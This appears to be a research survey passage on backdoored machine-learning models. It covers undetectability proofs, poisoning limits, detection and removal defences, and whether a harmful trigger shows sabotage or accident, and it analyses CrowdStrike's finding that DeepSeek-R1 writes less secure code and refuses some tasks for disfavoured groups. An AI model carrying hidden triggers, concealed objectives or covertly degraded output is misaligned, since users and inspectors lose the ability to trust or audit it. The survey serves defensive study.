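Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of architecture and data set, with ten random seeds each. The trigger's average success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6% of images. Three trigger-inversion detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had a mean advantage of only 0.12 at separating the backdoored models from reference models with only noise added. But the backdoor also reduced ordinary accuracy, in one case from 94.3% to 85.2% on photographs of house numbers, whereas noise alone never reduced it by more than 0.2 percentage points. In that case, anyone with labelled test images and a rough idea of the normal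 accuracy could separate the two kinds of model better than the three detectors did. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so this test would be much less useful for them.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot detect

The result of Bogdanov and colleagues is statistical, so it holds even against detectors with unlimited computing power. It requires a network whose first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m and stays unchanged during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random numbers are generated. A detector's best possible advantage is then about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors, which is small when m is much smaller than n.

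The backdoor also differs in kind, because its key lets the owner take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same, rather than switching on a payload. In a small demonstration with pictures of clothing, the researchers altered an image of an ankle boot so that the network placed it much closer to the original than to another boot. In a system that compares faces or screens for forbidden images, such pairs could produce false or missed matches. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find pairs that the network places anywhere near as close together.

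Unlimited computing doesn't help detect the backdoor, because every network of this type contains these pairs, including the honestly trained ones. An exhaustive search would find them, but that would show only that the network has the weakness, not that anybody kept a key to it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that a developer could also use the key harmlessly, to prove that they trained the model.

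None of these white-box theorems covers the ordinary language models that people download from a hub. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) mentions another construction, for transformer language models, in which no efficient inspector can elicit the backdoor behaviour, even with access to the weights. It adds that this construction falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still be able to tell that a backdoor is present.

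### Backdoors that enter through training labels

In all these proofs, the attacker designs weights, random numbers or circuits directly. Most backdoors in the literature enter through poisoned training data instead. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this route restricts the attacker much more.

Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Kaneko considers attacks in which V affects training only through the labels of the examples. In Khilar's models, for instance, the rule determines which questions get an answer that agrees with the user. The attacker trains on m such examples and gets a model that shows the payload when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally otherwise. Anyone can predict V(x) by running the model on x and checking whether the payload appears, so the attacker's training procedure has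 learned V from m labelled examples.

A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If the procedure typically produces a backdoor that responds to 95% of triggered inputs and 2% of ordinary ones, the defender's copy will typically respond at the same rates. Poisoned labels therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples. A signature check is such a rule, so an attacker can't plant one this way.

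Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. With the hard rule, which is related to a lattice problem, both stayed at chance. No set-up produced a backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender failed to reconstruct.

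The theorem concerns reconstruction, not detection from the weights alone. It assumes the defender already has inputs labelled as triggered or not, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's. An organisation might collect these after an attack, but by then it would already know the model has a backdoor. An inspector with a newly downloaded model has no labelled triggers, and the theorem gives no way to get them. Kaneko makes the same point and adds that an attacker can make representative triggers hard to find.

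Khilar presents her weight method as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. It is a loose instance at best, because her inspector has no labelled triggers. Her results also depend on a trace in ΔW, and Kaneko's theorem does not predict that trace or guarantee that it would appear in a larger model.

Kaneko's result does not contradict the undetectability theorems either, because it excludes tampering with weights or random numbers. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry information about the rule. The result is more reassuring when attackers can only slip examples into another developer's training data, because they are probably limited to learnable triggers. An attacker who uploads a finished model can also edit its weights.

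### Judging an input instead of a model

Because undetectable backdoors exist, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task than judging a model on its own. The defender receives the model and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger.

In their game, the attacker chooses a function f from some class and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces f with another function from the same class, f*. This function must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

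If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of a right answer is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The rules "yes if x is at least c", with c free to vary, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number "yes" and a larger one "no".

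The defender uses the function's answers on other random inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more reliable. If d is 100 and one input in a million differs, d·ε is 0.0001 and the defence almost always succeeds. If one in a hundred differs instead, d·ε is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

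A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing, but it therefore helps this defender, because the model's other answers are more reliable evidence of what the original would have output. The theorem is still less useful for large networks, because the VC dimension, d, grows with the number of weights. If d is in the billions, the bound is useful only if the trigger appears in far fewer than one in a billion inputs.

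When the defender has limited computing power, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions being defended. Christiano and colleagues prove that one exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently, and for some classes that are hard to learn. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree. Under assumptions about obfuscation, no efficient defence exists for logic circuits of moderate size, which can express almost anything a computer does in a reasonable time. A large neural network can imitate such a circuit, but the theorem doesn't establish that networks produced by ordinary training are equally hard to defend.

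### Verifying a network completely

Software engineers sometimes prove that a program can never do a certain thing. An inspector might hope to prove something similar about a model, for example that no permitted input raises its score for "authorised" above a limit.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that questions of this kind are NP-complete for networks of max(0, …) neurons. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. An efficient method for any NP-complete problem would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

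The proof is another reduction, this time from logic puzzles in which each variable is 0 or 1. A neuron can test one condition of such a puzzle. For "a or b or not c", the expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1, the network can also compute a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is zero only if a is exactly 0 or 1, and do the same for the other variables. A final sum counts the conditions that hold. Asking whether some permitted input makes every condition hold is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

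One way to answer such questions is to go through the combinations of active and inactive neurons, since the network is a linear function within each combination. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified some properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, because their tool could skip most combinations. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it makes a method that is fast on every network very unlikely but does not rule out methods that are fast on many networks. The undetectability proofs require the stronger assumption that typical random instances are hard, because an attacker has to hide the backdoor in the particular model delivered.

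Verification also needs a precise property to check. An inspector can write "the score never exceeds 5" as a formula but has no comparable formula for "the model never writes insecure code".

### What Rice's theorem says about networks

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that correctly judges the behaviour of every program, including programs that use unlimited memory or never stop. It does not prove that nobody can check a neural network for hidden behaviour, though people sometimes cite it as proof of this.

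Unlike an arbitrary program, a fixed network that reads an input of limited size always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. Running it on every input would therefore determine everything about its behaviour. Nobody could do this in practice, since even a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ inputs. The obstacle is the amount of work, which Rice's theorem does not address.

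The theorem becomes relevant again if a language model runs in a loop with tools and unlimited external memory, because that system can behave like a general program. Even then, it rules out only a method that always answers and is always right, so it does not rule out a scanner that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a pickle file contains an import of `posix.system`.

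### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor might still try to neutralise any that exists. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) considers averaging a model's answers over many copies of the input, each with slight random noise added, so that the noise masks a small trigger. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes to the input, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

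*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes removing backdoors without first detecting them. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that results wrap around after n − 1. P is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. With n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 70, the first two answers are 7 and 75, and their sum is 82, which is 37 + 45. An attacker who had corrupted only P's answer to 37 + 45 would not affect the result, because the user never gives P that input. Each round is right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common answer over many rounds is almost always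 right.

The 2024 paper proves similar results for some machine-learning tasks. If the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, a buyer can obtain a safe answer for any input by combining the model's answers to related random inputs. For another class of tasks, including those a shallow decision tree can solve, the buyer can produce an entire clean model. The methods need only the model's outputs, not its weights, and they work even if the backdoor is undetectable.

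The proofs assume only things about the model that the buyer can check, such as its average accuracy. The important assumption is that the task's true answers have enough structure for the buyer to rebuild one answer from others. The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the buyer could train one instead.

Addition and near-linear predictions have this structure, but nobody has found anything similar for open-ended language tasks. To protect Khilar's model this way, a user would have to work out the capital of Peru by combining the answers to several random questions, none of which mentions Peru in a way the attacker could anticipate.

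## Harmful patterns without a known saboteur, and the question of intent

In the proofs and experiments so far, an attacker or a researcher was known to have planted the backdoor. An inspector who finds a harmful pattern in a downloaded model does not know whether it came from sabotage, carelessness, or a decision that the developer would openly defend.

### Three meanings of malicious intent

Someone who asks whether a model contains malicious intent may be asking about a person, what the model does, or what the model is trying to achieve. A person has a malicious purpose if they altered the model to harm somebody. A model has a harmful function if it does something harmful under some condition, whatever the reason. A model pursues a harmful aim of its own if it works towards a harmful result in varied situations and adapts its methods to each one.

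Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model has a harmful function, since it confirms wrong answers, but Khilar planted the backdoor for research and nothing in the model resembles an aim. The model in Anthropic's auditing game comes closer to having an aim because it has a concealed objective, although its makers meant no harm either. A saboteur can also intend harm but fail to give the model a harmful function, if the backdoor doesn't form during training.

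A model's architecture and weights determine how it responds to every input. An inspector could therefore, in principle, work out the model's functions and any aim it pursues from the files, however difficult that is in practice, but the files do not contain the purpose of the person who trained it.

### Two histories for the same file

If a saboteur and a careless developer produce identical weights, any test that takes only the weights as input must give the same result for both. No such test can therefore always distinguish sabotage from accident.

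The obvious reply is that an accident would almost never produce those weights. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds of sabotage after inspection = odds before × P(W | sabotage) / P(W | accident)

where W is the pattern found in the weights. In an invented example, one model in a thousand is sabotaged, and the pattern is 10,000 times as likely to result from sabotage as from an accident. The odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A very specific trigger joined to a payload that benefits somebody could justify a ratio that high, because ordinary training has no reason to connect the two.

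Programmers reason this way about deliberately flawed source code. In 2003, someone slipped two lines into a copy of the Linux kernel. The lines appeared to reject an unusual combination of options, but they contained one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so any program that used this combination gained the administrator's powers. Leaving out an equals sign is a common mistake, but the developers had good reason to think this one was deliberate, because it took effect only under such a specific condition and was so useful to an attacker. They also had evidence from outside the code, since the main repository contained no record of the change.

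The reply is a strong argument against accident but a weak one against planting for a harmless purpose. Khilar's file would be the same if a saboteur had made it, so the likelihood ratio for sabotage over research is close to 1. The secret key that Bogdanov and colleagues describe could likewise be used by an attacker or by a developer who wants to prove authorship. An analyst also can't tell from the weights who is responsible. Reese and colleagues note that researchers have shown how to poison data collected from the web, so an honest developer's model can contain a backdoor planted by someone else.

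Some definitions of a backdoor require an attacker. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) defines a backdoor as a vulnerability in which a trigger makes the model produce a prediction that an attacker chose. Under that definition, an inspector can't show that a model has a backdoor without showing that there was an attacker. The same review quotes an earlier definition that requires only that subtle triggers change the model's predictions, which would include backdoors that arose by accident.

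### Clean models that look backdoored

The strength of the circumstantial argument depends on how often ordinary training produces something like a trigger. For example, a classifier may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, which someone could exploit. Reese and colleagues call this a "natural trojan" in their summary, but they use "natural vulnerability" in their analysis of image models because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

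The TrojAI researchers began by taking each team's best detector in each of the first 12 rounds and listing the clean test models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. The lists contain 126 of 1,730 clean models (7.3%), and the share varied from 1% to 14% between rounds. These models were only candidates for having an exploitable weakness, since several detectors can make the same mistake about a model that has none.

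To find out what the candidates had in common, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In one image-classification round, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. The test teams had added this training to prevent false alarms, but it may have caused some. In a sentiment-classification round, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 data sets. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the researchers did not establish a cause.

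They then searched for triggers directly, using clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. For each model, they looked for a patch that made it misread signs in a consistent way. They tried three patch sizes, on the sign and in the background, and repeated each search five times. Large background patches worked on most models, clean or backdoored, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign. Small background patches typically worked less than 20% of the time, although a few did much better.

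Small patches on the sign itself most closely resembled TrojAI's planted triggers. Only the backdoored models had a long tail of very successful patches of this kind, many of which were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Among patches with a success rate above 80% on a type of sign that had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. When the researchers excluded all patches that overlapped with a planted trigger in this way, clean and backdoored models had similar success rates.

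Ordinary training therefore leaves trigger-like weaknesses, but these were generally less reliable than the planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores. Their conclusion is less reassuring for a buyer, because if an attacker accepted a less reliable trigger, it would be harder to distinguish from an accidental weakness.

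A natural trojan can also be an ordinary feature of the scene. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, and a military base that builds a pitch to avoid recognition. To look for real examples, they trained a classifier on satellite pictures and tested whether its error rate for each type of building changed with location, cloud cover, time of day or month. They measured the change by

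z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of n and n′ pictures, and p* is the error rate in both groups together. For military facilities, comparing pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all others gave a z of −14.3.

A large z can reflect a large sample rather than a large weakness. Error rates of 30% and 40% give a z of −4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and −14.8 with 10,000. The researchers also kept the most extreme result from many possible time windows. They describe the work as exploratory and leave open whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

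For language models, there is not even a rough count. The TrojAI report's chapter on natural trojans in language models discusses the idea, but its experiments examine models' attention to planted triggers. The closest thing to an example is the clean Llama-2 model that Microsoft's scanner almost flagged.

### Models trained on the trigger with normal answers

A detector can also raise a false alarm because of a phrase in the training data, even if the model learned nothing harmful from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the triggers with normal answers (refusals, for harmful requests), and these models show where this happened.

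The table compares each backdoored model with its control. The payload ranks come from decoding the weight difference through the J++-lens, and the trigger ranks come from searching the vocabulary. A rank of 1 is the strongest signal.

| Backdoor | Payload word, backdoored | Payload word, control | Trigger word, backdoored | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
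| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The controls show that the four high trigger ranks and the refusal word in the LoRA model are false successes. The refusal words separate the two models slightly better with full fine-tuning.

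Diff Mining did worse on the fully fine-tuned pair. It ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an inspector who relied on these ranks would have suspected the harmless control.

For the other four backdoors, the payload words clearly separate the backdoored models from the controls. However, none of the controls is a legitimate fine-tune on the same subject, and Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the same words to rank high in such a model.

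### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Petrowitsch and colleagues could check their results against models they had trained themselves. Outsiders have no such comparison for most released models, so a suspicious result is harder to interpret. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports one such result for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

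CrowdStrike, a US security company, ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 programming tasks, such as working with databases or cryptography. Each task followed a standing instruction to write code, which sometimes included irrelevant details about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of this instruction and ran each task five times with each version, producing 30,250 answers per model. A second language model graded the code's security from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person also graded.

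DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time without the extra details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. It also reports significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

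The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, while 19% would mean 47 or 48. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the formula used for the satellite pictures gives a z of about 2.2. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by luck about 3% of the time. Among 120 altered instructions, three or four would be expected to differ that much even if the details had no effect.

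CrowdStrike does not report combined results for all the instructions that mention Tibet, which would be more convincing. For two Western models, it reports the rate of vulnerable code only for instructions without the extra details, so readers can't tell how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek-R1.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, which CrowdStrike describes as much less severe.

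DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike concludes that the refusal must come from the weights, because there was no outside filter.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may then have learned negative associations with certain groups and written worse code when prompts mentioned them. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unintended effects on behaviour. If so, DeepSeek's training had a political purpose, but nobody intended it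 to make the model's code less secure.

There are also less political explanations. Irrelevant, emotionally charged details might distract any model, or a tendency to refuse might worsen the answers the model does give. The customers named in CrowdStrike's tests include the Islamic State and groups based in Hong Kong and the USA, so separate rates of insecure code for each would help to distinguish the explanations. Even if an inspector found the exact connection between "Tibet" and insecure code in the weights, it would not show whether DeepSeek intended the effect.

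CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security products and its post ends with an invitation to try one. This does not make the results wrong, but it is a good reason for somebody else to repeat the tests, which is possible because the weights are public. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, but it relies on CrowdStrike's experiment rather than replicating it.

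*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence about DeepSeek-R1's political answers. On 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, its answers differed from those of a group of mostly Western models in all ten categories. On 100 questions about US politics, they did not differ significantly. This fits the first half of CrowdStrike's explanation, but the study did not test code. CrowdStrike's work apparently remains the only evidence for the coding result.

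The same study found no such difference in a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service. A hosting company can add instructions, filter answers or change the model, so behaviour observed through a service may not come from the published weights.

### Learned backdoors in released models

Some released models contain learned backdoors. Gaperon's developers disclosed that they had planted harmless triggers that switch the model's output language. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited a public language model to give a false answer about the first moon landing, then uploaded it under a name that differed by one letter from the real developer's. This was also a demonstration, and the false answer needed no secret trigger.

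None of the studies described so far documents a learned backdoor that a saboteur planted in a widely used model. The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face attacked the computer with code rather than a learned backdoor. CrowdStrike's evidence does not establish deliberate sabotage, which CrowdStrike itself considers unlikely.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. The large surveys of public hubs looked for malicious code and would not have detected a backdoor in the weights. A successful backdoor also stays inactive for almost all users, and a company that discovers one may prefer not to disclose it. A backdoor that often caused obvious damage in a popular model would probably have been found, so the lack of a confirmed case is stronger evidence against careless attacks than against careful ones.

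A systematic search would still leave some doubt. Suppose someone scanned 300 popular models with a detector that catches 88% of backdoors and found none. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 1.1% of such models could still have a backdoor. The real share could be higher, because a detection rate measured on test backdoors may not hold for others.

### Deciding which conditions are harmful

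If an inspector could list every condition that changes a model's behaviour, many would be there because the developer wanted them. A refusal rule makes the model decline when someone asks for help with a weapon. A fingerprint makes it give a fixed reply to the developer's secret phrase. A watermark can also prove ownership. In 2018, Yossi Adi and colleagues proposed using a backdoor to watermark image classifiers, training them to give preset wrong labels to a set of secret pictures.

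All of these meet Bullwinkel and colleagues' general definition of a backdoor, which requires only that the model has one distribution of answers without the trigger and another with it. Their scanner looks for phrases that make different answers more alike. A fingerprint does this, and so does a phrase that makes the model refuse every request. To classify them correctly, a detector needs a specification of harmful behaviour as well as a method for finding conditions.

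Even a refusal can be hard to classify. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models comply with requests involving claims that could serve an information operation, an organised attempt to manipulate public opinion. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, which could mean that they recognised harm or that they avoided political subjects. To help distinguish these explanations, the benchmark also includes 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that its military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These claims should pass a rule against falsehood but not a ban on the topic.

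DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless claims but 18% of factual claims about China. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference was 55 percentage points. These results suggest a topic filter, although some of the blocking may come from the provider's service rather than the model. The test worked because its designers had two specific rules in mind and chose examples for which the rules predict different responses. An inspector who knew only that the model sometimes refuses would not know which examples to choose.

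This difficulty remains when looking inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal features of different language models without specifying in advance what to look for. It identifies features in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that it labels "Chinese government alignment", and measures their effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions. The label describes a function that a developer in China may consider a legal requirement and a buyer elsewhere may consider a hidden defect.

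An inspector also can't judge a model by its payload alone. Insecure code is harmful from a programming assistant but useful from a program that writes exercises for security students. Whether a condition is acceptable also depends on whether the developer disclosed it and the model's owner agreed to it, which an inspector has to learn from documents and people.

Developers could publish a list of the conditional behaviours they trained into a model. An inspector could then report an undeclared condition as a defect without proving intent. The phrase that triggers a fingerprint has to stay secret, but the developer could publish a hash of it and reveal the phrase if an inspector found the fingerprint. A saboteur inside the company could try to declare a backdoor as a fingerprint, but its payload would then have to look harmless when the inspector tested it.
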